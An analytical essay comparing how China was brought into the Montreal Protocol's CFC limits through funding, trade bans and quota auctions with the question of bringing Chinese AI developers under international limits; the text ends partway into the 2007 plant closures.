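# Chinese AI developers and the Chinese CFC producers of the 1990s: bringing late entrants under common limits

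## Background: CFC makers, AI developers and late entrants

A late entrant is a producer that develops after a few others have come to dominate an industry. China's makers of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were late entrants in the 1980s, and the Chinese companies that train large AI models are late entrants now. The CFC makers eventually came under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, after other governments had offered China money and extra time and threatened to cut off trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. No comparable treaty limits what Chinese and American AI developers may build. The two industries are very different, but in both, a limit that the established producers accept is much less effective if the newcomer ignores it.

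### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Researchers at General Motors developed them in the 1920s as a safer refrigerant, and the chemical company DuPont sold them for decades under the name Freon. Because CFCs are cheap, stable and non-toxic, manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronic parts.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs are stable enough to drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light through, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts. Scientists at first expected ozone to decline slowly, but in 1985 a British team reported a deep seasonal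 loss over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole, and the politics of CFCs changed quickly.

Governments signed the Protocol in Montreal in September 1987. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, set out its terms for the US Department of Energy. Countries had to hold their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, come down to 80% of those levels from July 1993, and reach 50% from July 1998. For halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, the treaty required only a freeze. Its definition of consumption is simple:

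consumption = production + imports − exports

The negotiators weighted each chemical by its ozone depletion potential, a measure of how much ozone it destroys relative to CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-115 counted as 0.6 tonnes and a tonne of halon-1301 as ten tonnes. A country could shift between chemicals within a group so long as the group's weighted total stayed under the limit. McDonald explains that the negotiators counted chemicals at the factory and the border because the users were too many and too scattered to monitor.

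The original *Article 5*, as the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes it, let any developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year delay each step by ten years, provided it stayed below that limit in the meantime. These became known as Article 5 countries. China had about 1.13 billion people in 1990, so its ceiling would have been roughly 340,000 tonnes a year, well above the 242,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs that American plants made in 1987. China was using far less than its ceiling, so it could increase its consumption greatly and still qualify for the delay.

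In June 1990 the parties met in London and amended the treaty to end CFC production, since halving it would not save the ozone layer. The deadline was 2000 for developed countries and 2010 for developing ones, according to the US agency NOAA's summary, *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* Two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the developed countries' deadline forward to 1996.

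UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* also created the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries pay into it, on top of their other aid, to cover the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in Article 5 countries, meaning the extra expense of doing without the controlled chemicals. The amendment acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving funds and technology. If a country had taken every practicable step and still could not comply because it lacked them, it could notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties could not then begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the matter.

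The treaty used trade restrictions to press countries to join. From January 1990, parties had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from January 1993 they had to ban exports to them. Bans on imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, were to follow. Parties also agreed to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to countries outside the treaty. Such a country could avoid the chemical and product bans if the parties found that it was complying with the treaty anyway.

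DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, notes that two-thirds of the parties could vote to speed up the schedule for chemicals already under control, and that the new schedule bound every party, including those that had voted against it. After the London meeting, such a vote also needed majorities among both developing and developed countries, so neither group could tighten the limits over the other's opposition.

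Every country has since joined. NOAA puts the fall in human emissions of ozone-depleting substances between 1987 and 2022 at almost 80%.

### The argument from few producers

People often begin explaining the Montreal Protocol's success with the small number of producers. If a few firms in a few countries make nearly all of a product, a few governments can decide its future, and inspectors know where to look. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) puts the number of manufacturers at only 15, based on a single source. That figure is rough at best, since McDonald lists seven makers of CFCs and halons in the United States alone.

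In 1987 the United States and the European Economic Community made 618,000 of the 807,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that companies reported to the American chemical manufacturers' association, or about 77%. Producers in the Soviet Union and China did not report, so the American and European share of world output was somewhat lower. DuPont alone held nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s, according to *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe's (1997) study of the company's strategy.

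The small number of CFC producers also mattered because the same few firms could expect to sell the replacements. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity by the 1980s. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price, and that making them would take research and capital that DuPont had and smaller rivals lacked. Customers would never have paid that much while CFCs were still on sale. A worldwide limit would remove the cheaper option, and DuPont came out in favour of international regulation in 1986.

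DeSombre shows that DuPont had dropped its research on CFC substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed it only in 1986, when negotiations were under way, so the substitutes were not ready in advance. The prospect of regulation did at least as much to bring about the substitutes as they did to make regulation possible.

### The AI developers

In September 2024, a commenter on Dlal's Effective Altruism Forum post about the treaty's anniversary dismissed ozone as an exceptionally easy problem because the industry was so concentrated. Someone replied that AI is heavily concentrated too, with a handful of laboratories at the frontier, all in one country, so a temporary pause would not be hard to arrange.

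Half of this has held up. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) still describes frontier development as concentrating in a handful of firms, and the leading ones, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. The part about one country has aged badly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works from an estimate that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Seven Chinese developers come up most often:

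- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023.
- The Qwen team at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, which builds the Qwen family of models.
- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models.
- Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, which came out of research at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up that works on video and speech as well as text.
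- ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, whose Doubao is a chatbot for the Chinese market.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, which develops the Hunyuan models.

Several of the Chinese AI developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. All of the developers have had to work around US export controls, which require a government licence to export certain goods, including the most powerful AI chips, to China.

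### Why the newcomers matter

The United States unilaterally banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. Reported world output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had peaked at about 813,000 tonnes in 1974 and, according to McDonald, fell below 600,000 tonnes in 1982. By 1987 it was back at 806,000 tonnes, partly because of new uses and partly because of growth in other countries. Maxwell and Briscoe give an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban, while European firms, whose governments had rejected the American approach, kept selling CFCs for spray cans.

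Those European firms were established producers, so the episode is evidence that production moves away from a limit, but only indirect evidence about newcomers. The figures for 1987 are more relevant to newcomers. Reported output rose that year by about 1% in the European Community and just under 2% in the United States. Everywhere else it rose by 36%, which accounts for 50,000 of the 58,000 tonnes of growth worldwide. Most of the reporting companies were American, European or Japanese, so established producers were probably responsible for much of this growth. A few companies can continue to control an industry while its plants spread to many countries. DeSombre describes a later example, in which companies from countries with early deadlines set up joint ventures in countries with late ones and kept producing there.

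Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told delegates in London that existing parties already accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. He still warned that there could be no meaningful Protocol without incentives for the newly industrialising countries outside it, two of which held over a third of the world's people (UNEP, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990). Tolba did not name the two, but China and India fit the description, and both had sent delegations to London as non-parties. The worry was how much they would produce in 2000 or 2010 if nobody gave them a reason to avoid CFCs.

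A country outside an AI treaty could move sooner than one outside a CFC treaty. In Finke's example, China and the NATO countries join a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model, and a country outside it that had been well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap. That country would be roughly level with the leaders as soon as its data centre was running, and the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took around four months. Finke therefore recommends letting members leave on four months' notice. If China were the outsider, it would start much closer to the leaders than the country in Finke's example. If American developers paused and Chinese developers did not, the American lead might be gone in about seven months, though Chinese developers could also slow down without a leader to learn from.

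Distance also protects the leading AI developers less than it protected the leading CFC makers. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so firms built plants near large markets. An open-weight model costs almost nothing to send abroad, and a customer whose American supplier had stopped improving its model could switch to a Chinese model the same day.

A small group of like-minded countries could agree first and recruit others later. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) says that such clubs make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries afterwards. The Montreal Protocol started with a minority of the world's states, and the rest joined only after its members had renegotiated the terms in London.

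### Whose industry, and four questions

The term "late entrant" reflects the incumbents' point of view. So does calling either industry Western-led, which overlooks Japan, probably the third-largest CFC producer in 1986 after the European Community and the United States. Developing countries in 1990 did not see themselves as latecomers spoiling an agreement. One delegate in London complained that the treaty required them to keep production and consumption 70% below the level of the developed countries, which had done most of the damage.

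The label "late entrant" fits AI even less well, because China presents itself as a co-leader in the field. The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Outsiders increasingly agree that China is a leader, if not that it should become the main centre. The British institute Chatham House, for example, calls the United States and China the dominant powers in AI. A government that sees itself as a leader is unlikely to accept terms written for a developing country catching up. "Entrant" is still a useful word for who arrived second, but it implies nothing about who should set the rules.

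Four questions apply to every case, whether the product is a gas or a model.

A country outside the Montreal Protocol risked losing trade, which it could recover by joining. American chip controls also deny China something it wants, but no agreement exists that China could sign to have them lifted.

What did the others offer it? In 1990 they offered a ten-year delay, money and help with technology.

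The Montreal Protocol binds governments, so its effect depends largely on whether each government can make its own factories comply. A similar agreement on AI would depend on whether governments could do the same with their AI companies.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own figures each year. The Stimson Center notes recurring problems with the accuracy and timeliness of these reports, although the international agencies that carry out the Multilateral Fund's projects provide some confirmation. Even this level of verification may be hard to achieve for AI. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept inspections that would give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States, which can regulate its own companies whenever it chooses, has no incentive to bind them by treaty.

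## Why China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991

China did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It joined in June 1991, a year after the London meeting that created the Multilateral Fund. The fullest account of the decision, *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003), relies heavily on interviews Zhao held with Chinese officials, mostly in 1997. By then some of those officials had been handling the treaty's money for several years, and they may have given that money more weight in hindsight than they did at the time.

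### The ministries' debate

Chinese interest in the ozone layer began with scientists. In 1984 Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, started studying the effects of ozone loss and China's potential part in causing it. Her research attracted national attention, and Song Jian, the head of the State Science and Technology Commission, sent observers to a UNEP working group in Rome in May 1986. So China was following the negotiations more than a year before other governments signed the treaty.

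In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the National Environmental Protection Agency (NEPA) to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of signing the protocol. Two ministries with a large stake in industry opposed signing. Officials at the Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that China would have to import substitutes for CFCs, which would hurt its own chemical companies, and that some plants, most of them new, would close. The State Planning Commission argued that China had neither the money nor the technology to replace CFCs, and that membership would hold back the economy.

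The Ministry of Light Industry supported joining the protocol. It supervised household refrigerator manufacturers, which under the treaty's trade rules would not be able to sell refrigerators containing CFCs to member countries unless China joined. Its officials told the Planning Commission that giving up CFCs would do little economic damage as long as substitutes were available.

Some officials also felt that China had an international duty to cut its use of the chemicals. They saw an opportunity for China to lead developing countries in demanding financial and technical help, for which the 1987 treaty had no specific provisions. Supporters and opponents of the treaty could agree on this demand, and the ministries decided that China would stay out until the treaty guaranteed aid to China and other developing countries. Such a guarantee would answer the Planning Commission's main objection.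 The light industry ministry could wait for it because the ban on refrigerators was still some years off.

### The ban on trade with non-members

The ban on importing refrigerators from countries outside the protocol was to take effect later than the ban on importing CFCs themselves. Under UNEP's text of the original *Article 4*, members first had to agree on a list of products containing CFCs, and then had a year after the list took effect to ban imports of those products. UNEP's amended text of *Article 4* set January 1992 as the deadline for the list. Members adopted the list at their third meeting in June 1991, the month China joined, according to UNEP's record of their decisions. No member was yet required to ban imports of Chinese refrigerators, so the light industry ministry had based its argument on the threat of a ban.

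Article 4 also required members to decide whether it was feasible to ban trade in goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, which would include electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett reports that experts judged such a ban impracticable and the members never adopted it (Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). Zhao and Ortolano write, incorrectly, that the article itself prohibited this trade. If Chinese officials read it the same way, they overestimated what their exporters stood to lose.

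The supply of CFCs was a more pressing worry, since China imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991. The 1987 text prohibited only developing-country members from exporting CFCs to non-members, starting in January 1993, but the London Amendment extended the prohibition to every member. Had China stayed out, it would have had about eighteen months to find other suppliers or replace the imports with domestic production. It probably could have managed this eventually, since its output grew enough to cut imports to 5% of consumption by 1997. But the treaty's curbs on CFC technology, which also ruled out new subsidies, aid or credit for exports of the equipment, would have made the expansion slower and more expensive.

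These bans all applied to "any State not party to this Protocol", so they ceased to apply to a country once it joined, without a vote. Under the amended article, however, a country still counted as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it had not accepted. China therefore could not accept only the limits on the original CFCs and still trade freely in the chemicals that the London meeting had added.

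### Bargaining for a fund

At a conference in London in March 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed a global fund to help his country give up CFCs. He wanted the industrialised countries to pay for all of it and to supply the more expensive substitutes free of charge, according to Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010). Chinese delegates formally proposed a fund two months later in Helsinki, at the first meeting of the protocol's members. India, which also expected its CFC production to grow, lobbied alongside China. Both argued that the rich countries had done most of the damage and that poorer ones had to deal with poverty and disease first.

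China attended the Helsinki meeting only as an observer, but UNEP's *Report of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1989) records that the members added it to their list of developing countries. China needed that status to claim the ten-year delay and, later, the funding.

Zhao and Ortolano attribute China's bargaining power to the fact that it made and used more ozone-depleting chemicals than any other developing country, and that its use could increase rapidly. The potential growth mattered more, because existing members already made and used the great majority of the chemicals, and a Chinese refusal to join would have left only a small part of the problem at the time unaddressed. But China had twelve CFC factories by 1989, and Pfluger cites a projection from earlier studies that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all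 four kept to the 1987 rules. Such projections depend heavily on assumptions about how fast incomes will rise.

If the projection was even roughly right, China signing the treaty on its 1987 terms would have helped the rich countries little. They needed China to give up growth that those terms allowed, and China had no reason under the treaty to do so. The growth was easy to believe in because it would happen if China just kept making refrigerators for its own population, even with no hostility towards the treaty.

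The members worked out the principles of the fund in Nairobi in August 1989, at a meeting that Chinese and Indian delegates attended. According to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989), they agreed that only developing countries that had joined the treaty should receive money. One delegation worried that it would be counterproductive to refuse help to a non-member that wanted to give up CFCs. The others saw the refusal as an incentive to join, and the chairman concluded that the money should both compensate countries for the cost of switching and persuade them to become members.

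Delegates at the Nairobi meeting also listed costs that the fund might cover, including buying patents, retraining workers, converting factories, scrapping CFC plants and building replacements of the same capacity. They left open whether the fund should pay for lost jobs, which would be hard to measure.

By the following May the negotiators had a rough estimate of what it would cost to include the countries still outside the Protocol. UNEP's *The proposed tripartite functions in the Funding Mechanisms for Montreal Protocol* (1990) put capital spending over three years at about $120 million for existing members, plus another $100–120 million if China, India, Brazil and others took part. Technical help and administration brought the total to $240–260 million. An American representative later estimated $150–200 million.

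In London in June 1990, the protocol's members agreed to a Multilateral Fund of $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined (UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund*). Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. One large potential contributor, unnamed in the official report, agreed on condition that the fund set no precedent for other negotiations.

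The ministries in Beijing had asked for both money and technology, but they got less of what they wanted on technology. Pfluger describes the London Amendment as requiring developed countries to transfer the best available substitutes so that developing countries would not depend on foreign suppliers, which was the chemical ministry's original fear. But private companies owned most of the technology. A delegate from a developing country complained in London that rich countries could pass laws to stop the export of CFC technology but claimed they could not guarantee the transfer of its replacements (UNEP).

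After the members adopted the new text, the Chinese delegate said he would recommend that his government ratify it, and the Indian delegate made a similar promise. The fund came into being in January 1991. China ratified the London Amendment that June with the approval of the National People's Congress, its legislature. In December 1992 a British minister told Parliament that the government would pay its share of a "US$240 million fund" (Hansard (1992)), which is the original sum plus all of the extra $80 million.

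### The participation condition

No government can force another to sign a treaty, so a treaty must make membership more attractive to each country than staying out. This is difficult for ozone because a country outside the treaty still benefits from the ozone that the members protect. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved that in a simple model only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. What counts as small depends on the problem, and the limit can be anywhere from two countries to 200 or more.

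Barrett's reasoning about the Montreal Protocol leads to a simple condition. A country joins if

B + S + T ≥ C

where

- B is the benefit to the country of the additional ozone protection that its own membership brings about.
- S is the side payment, in money or technology.
- T is the trade loss that the country avoids by joining.
- C is its cost of complying, including any profits from CFCs that it gives up.

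B leaves out the protection a country would get from other members anyway, so it is usually small. It is larger for a country like China, which had about a fifth of the world's people and would have kept a fair share of the benefit of its own restraint. Before China joined, a spokesman for its environment agency made much the same point, saying that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down. But he also said that the call for modernisation was so irresistible that China would go on producing the chemicals. In effect, he thought that B was substantial but less than C.

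Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying would cost a country 100 and its own benefit from joining would be 20. The fund offers 50, and staying out would cost the country 40 in lost trade.

| What the members do | B + S + T | C | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 100 | Stays out |
| Offer money only | 20 + 50 = 70 | 100 | Stays out |
| Threaten trade only | 20 + 40 = 60 | 100 | Stays out |
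| Do both | 20 + 50 + 40 = 110 | 100 | Joins |

The trade threat also lowers the amount the fund must offer to bring this country in, from at least 80 to 40.

Barrett describes the real offer as more generous than the one in the example. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), he argues that paying the "agreed incremental costs" left developing countries no worse off for joining, while the trade threat made them worse off for staying out. The money would have been sufficient by itself if it covered every cost, making S equal to C, but full coverage was uncertain. Recipients and donors had to agree on which costs counted, the donors had committed for only three years, and $240 million had to serve every eligible country. China could reasonably expect to bear some of the cost itself, and the trade it would keep by joining helped make up the difference.

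A trade threat also has to be credible. Trade restrictions hurt the countries that impose them as well as their targets, and Barrett notes that punishments generally become less credible as they become more severe. He thinks this threat was credible because the members feared that CFC production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. Shutting out those countries' products would help prevent that, so the members had their own reason to carry out the threat.

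Barrett adds that the members never had to impose the restrictions. This claim fits the ban on refrigerators well, which took effect after China joined. It fits the ban on CFC imports less well, because that ban had bound members since January 1990, when China and India had not yet joined.

The condition treats a country as a single decision-maker, but in China the costs and benefits fell to different ministries. The chemical ministry's factories would bear much of C, while the light industry ministry's exporters would benefit most from T. A payment large enough for the country as a whole could still have failed to bring China in if none of it reached the chemical industry. The Nairobi list included the costs of scrapping and replacing CFC plants, which gave opponents of joining a reason to expect some of the money.

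### How much the money mattered

A common explanation is that China joined in return for funding, and the timing supports this. The 1987 text already included both the ten-year delay and the trade ban, but China stayed out. The London meeting created the fund, but it also required developing countries to end CFC production completely instead of halving it. China joined within a year, despite the stricter requirement. Aid was also the condition that the Chinese ministries had set for joining.

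But trade pressure increased over the same period. In May 1989 the treaty had 36 countries and the European Community as members. By June 1990 it had about 60 members, and another 17 countries joined over the following year, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Each new member reduced the market open to non-members, and the London Amendment had tightened the ban on exports to them. The dates alone don't show how much of China's decision was due to the money and how much to the trade ban.

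Comparing industries helps a little in separating the effects of the trade ban and the fund. Chinese refrigerator makers earned substantial revenue from exports, so the ban threatened them directly, while foam makers sold mostly at home and had little to fear from it. Pfluger, drawing on Zhao and Ortolano's other research, says money from the fund was the main reason industries that sold mostly at home changed. The trade ban by itself would have given the government a reason to convert its export factories but much less reason to convert the rest.

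Zhao and Ortolano call the fund the "dominant incentive". Pfluger also ranks side payments above the trade threat, but he relies on their work and other published studies, so his agreement adds little independent evidence. Their ranking seems right about why China went from refusing to join to joining, but it explains less about why the ministries were willing to negotiate at all. The ministries were preoccupied with trade when they assessed the treaty, and the light industry ministry wanted to join before anyone had promised a fund. "In return for funding" accurately describes China's terms, but China would have had less reason to offer terms if staying out had not threatened its trade.

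China's reputation was a weaker motive, and at first it was also a reason to stay out. Zhao and Ortolano report that the government wanted to appear responsible and cooperative. It also wanted to keep a leading voice among developing countries, so for several years it refused to sign until they received aid. Joining became good for China's standing with both rich and poor countries only after the London meeting granted the aid.

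The ambitions of the environment agency, NEPA, are harder to separate from the money. NEPA stood to gain staff, training and influence over other ministries by running the programme. The Planning Commission and the chemical and light industry ministries all wanted to lead the work, and objected that NEPA had little experience of managing projects or dealing with international organisations. The State Council chose NEPA, which then had a strong reason to make the programme succeed. But much of what the agency and the ministries had competed for came from the fund, and their rivalry better explains how seriously China took its obligations after 1991 than why it accepted them.

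India received the same offer and faced the same trade ban, but joined only in 1992 (Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*). According to Pfluger, the treaty had far less domestic support in India than in China. Two-thirds of the Indian businesses that used the chemicals were small or informal, and officials did not know how to find them all. The environment ministry saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular, and scientists preferred to work on local pollution. India's delay suggests that support from scientists and officials helped China join sooner, but such support was probably not essential, since India joined anyway.

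Funding did not settle a later dispute over methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. The members brought it under the treaty in 1992 through the Copenhagen Amendment. China could not receive further money for trials of alternatives until it ratified the amendment, but a decade later it still had not, despite the environment agency's urging. The agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly opposed ratification because they did not know whether the alternatives would work in Chinese soils and climates, and China needed the money partly to find out. Funding, reputation and the agency's ambitions all favoured joining, as they had in 1991, but they were not enough when nobody could estimate what giving up methyl bromide would cost. CFCs had been an easier case because foreign companies were already developing substitutes and China had until 2010 to adopt them.

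After joining, China continued to treat its obligations as part of an exchange. In 1996 the government said it would meet the treaty's requirements if it received enough money and the technology it needed. Officials feared, with some reason, that rich countries would stop paying if they lost interest in the ozone layer. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects, and some experts believed that donors had slowed their payments once the developing countries had joined. The ban on trade with non-members no longer applied to China, so its compliance depended more on the prospect of further payments.

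## How China's CFC plants were paid and licensed to close

China made more CFCs after it joined the Montreal Protocol than before. By 1997 it accounted for 34% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to Zhao and Ortolano. UNEP's *China Closes Ozone Depleting Chemical Plants* (2007) reports that China's CFC output peaked at 55,000 tonnes in 1998.

None of this broke the treaty. As an Article 5 country, China did not have to freeze its CFC output until July 1999. The World Bank (2014), which carries out many of the Multilateral Fund's projects, reports that Chinese use of the chemicals grew by over 12% a year from 1986 to 1997. At that rate, it would have roughly doubled in the six years after China joined. Refrigerators, foams and fire-fighting equipment were among the country's fastest-growing industries. Even so, consumption in 1997 was only about 0.07 kilograms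 per person, far below the Article 5 ceiling of 0.3.

China's share of world output also rose because other producers left the market. Industrialised countries stopped making the main halons in 1994 and CFCs in 1996. At its peak, China made less than a tenth of what American and European plants had reported in 1987, but with those plants closed, this made it the world's largest producer. After the closures, China exported more CFCs and halons, mostly to South-East Asia.

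The treaty also gave China little reason to slow production early. The 1999 freeze held output at its average for 1995–97, so each extra tonne made in those years raised the later limit. Domestic demand is enough to explain the growth without assuming that anyone raised output to get a higher limit.

### Why paying for single projects failed

China missed the voluntary goals for 1996 in its country programme, the plan every country must submit to get money from the Fund. The Fund had approved China's programme in 1993. Zhao and Ortolano found that production in 1996 was 94% over the goal and consumption 65% over.

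The Fund was already paying for conversions by then, but only one factory at a time. Companies did not know how to write proposals that met the Fund's requirements, and the environment agency, NEPA, had too little experience to help them much. The World Bank concluded that the approach was slow and costly and gave no control over China's total CFC use. A refrigerator factory could convert with the Fund's money while new factories elsewhere in China started using CFCs.

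Chinese regulation did not fill the gap. Agencies had issued about 30 policies and rules, mostly circulars, which rank lowest in the Chinese legal system. Most applied only to new enterprises, and they generally included no penalties. NEPA had also left out the local environmental protection bureaus, which normally enforce its rules. NEPA said it did this to keep procedures simple, but some bureaus suspected it wanted to keep control of the Fund's money. Some bureaus learned of a project only when officials invited them to approve the finished plant. One bureau refused, and the factory opened six months late.

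The figures were also unreliable. Industrial ministries collected them, and a ministry could qualify for more money by reporting higher consumption, so some of the 1996 overrun may not have been real. But the ministries probably also missed some real consumption, because over 1,000 small foam makers received nothing from the Fund, and many had never heard of it or of the rules on CFCs.

### Paying for a falling national total

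In 1995 the Fund's secretariat introduced a different approach. The Fund's Executive Committee would approve a plan for a whole industry, such as halon production, and commit to paying the full extra cost of carrying it out. China would receive the money in yearly instalments, each paid only if it had met that year's industry-wide reduction target.

NEPA took up the idea of sector plans at once. It expected them to cost less per tonne eliminated and to provide steadier funding, because each plan covered several years. The government would also decide which companies received the money. Donors could see whether national output had fallen, which they could not tell from completed factory conversions.

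China started with halons because they are so destructive to ozone. Halon-1211, the main type in China, counts three times as heavily as CFC-11. With this weighting, Chinese halon production was about 41,000 tonnes in 1997, not far behind CFCs at 50,351 tonnes, according to the project data in the World Bank's *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*. China began carrying out the halon plan in 1998, and by 1999 both production and consumption were about 44% below their 1995–97 average. The treaty did not require even a freeze on halons until 2002.

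The comparison with the early 1990s suggests that money worked much better once it depended on a national total. But some of the improvement would probably have come anyway, because NEPA brought in the local bureaus in 1997 and the CFC freeze was approaching.

### The 1999 agreement

The Executive Committee applied the same approach to CFC production in March 1999. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) gives the agreement's value as $150 million. The Fund would pay China this sum over ten years to reduce and then close its entire CFC production capacity. The first two instalments came to $21.8 million. The full $150 million equalled about 15% of the Fund's total income since 1991.

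China helped write the terms of the agreement, which it proposed together with the United States, Canada, Italy, Brazil and India. India concluded its own agreement that November for $82 million, which also covered the eventual closure of its capacity to make HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that replaced many CFCs. China's agreement covered only CFCs, so China could later negotiate a separate payment for HCFCs.

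The number of factories depends on which ones count as CFC producers. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *China* reports a plan to dismantle production at 37 enterprises that made CFCs. UNEP counts 31 factories closed before July 2007 and six still open, which also adds up to 37, but the 31 include halon makers. The number of CFC factories was therefore probably somewhat lower than 37, though still well above the twelve of 1989.

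Ownership of the plants was mixed. In a 1997 interview with Zhao, a World Bank official said that one of the main obstacles to the whole phase-out was the number of enterprises, which were both state and non-state and came under different ministries. Economic reforms had also weakened the ministries' control over companies, so Beijing could not rely on an order through one ministry to stop every plant.

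The $150 million allows a rough calculation of what the closures cost:

$150 million ÷ 50,351 tonnes (output in 1997) ≈ $2,980 per tonne

$150 million ÷ 55,000 tonnes (output in 1998) ≈ $2,730 per tonne

The Fund paid a total of a little under $3 per kilogram of annual output to end production permanently. If the plants would otherwise have run for ten more years at the same rate, that comes to about 30 cents for each kilogram never made.

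Both per-tonne figures are based on output. Plants rarely run at full capacity all year, so the price per tonne of capacity was probably lower. Spreading the payments over ten years also reduced their value. Ten equal yearly payments, discounted at 5% a year, would have been worth about $116 million at the start, or $2,100–2,300 per tonne of output. But the World Bank lists the "accelerated phase-out" of CFCs and halons as a separate plan, so the $150 million may leave out the cost of closing early. According to the Bank, the Fund's grants for all the sector plans the Bank managed in China came to $440 million, about three times the amount for CFC production.

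### From a treaty limit to a firm's licence

The treaty and the 1999 agreement set limits for China as a whole, and the government had to turn them into limits for each factory. Each year the State Environmental Protection Administration (SEPA, called NEPA until 1998) set a national production quota in line with the phase-out plan and issued quotas to individual producers. A producer could sell its quota to another producer, which left the national total unchanged, or to the government, which could then retire it.

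SEPA distributed the Fund's money through a yearly auction. A factory offered to close all or part of a production line and named its price per kilogram, weighted by ozone depletion potential. SEPA accepted the cheapest offers first until that year's money ran out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the national quota must fall from 40,000 tonnes to 36,000 and SEPA has $10 million to spend. Three CFC factories make offers.

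| Factory | Output it would give up | Price per kilogram | Cost to SEPA | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 2,500 tonnes | $2 | $5 million | Accepted |
| B | 1,500 tonnes | $3 | $4.5 million | Accepted |
| C | 2,000 tonnes | $5 | $10 million | Rejected |

SEPA pays $9.5 million, retires 4,000 tonnes of quota and meets the target. Factory C keeps its quota for another year. The factories with the lowest closing costs close first, and SEPA does not need to know those costs in advance.

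Competition limited how far factories could bid above their true costs, but Zhao and Ortolano slightly overstate its effect when they argue that it gave factories a reason to bid close to those costs. SEPA paid each winner the price it had asked for, so factory B in the example could have asked for $3.30 and still won. A factory could also wait and try a higher price the following year, although the national quota would keep falling in the meantime. Even if some bids were padded, halon and CFC closures under the sector plans finished on time, while projects under the older system had usually run late.

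China also set quotas for imports. A government notice reproduced by BRICS Info set the 2006 quota at 380 tonnes of CFC-11 for medical inhalers and 2,200 tonnes of TCA, a cleaning solvent.

China still controls ozone-depleting chemicals in much this way. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes the present system as a combination of capacity control and quotas. The environment ministry usually bans new capacity for a chemical a couple of years before the treaty freezes it. It also sets the total capacity allowed and divides quotas among eligible companies that apply. No company may make, import or export the chemicals without a quota licence, which the ministry can refuse. Companies must also register their production, sales, use, recycling and disposal, but only so that the authorities know what they are doing. A quota licence specifies a quantity,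 unlike the permissions that Chinese regulators now require for some AI models.

A licence limits output only if someone checks the factory. From 1997, local bureaus inspected enterprises and collected data, which SEPA could compare with the ministries' figures. The 1999 agreement included training for all the bureaus, according to the environmental news service edie. Yang reports that local agencies now make regular inspections and unannounced spot checks while customs officers watch the borders, and that China relies more on administrative controls like these than on independent or public monitoring.

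### The closures of July 2007

China met the 1999 freeze, with CFC production slightly below the limit that year and consumption about 17% below it. The treaty then required China to halve both by 2005, but Chinese officials wanted to finish well before the final deadline of 2010. They feared that donors would lose interest, and they thought an early phase-out would cost less in the end.

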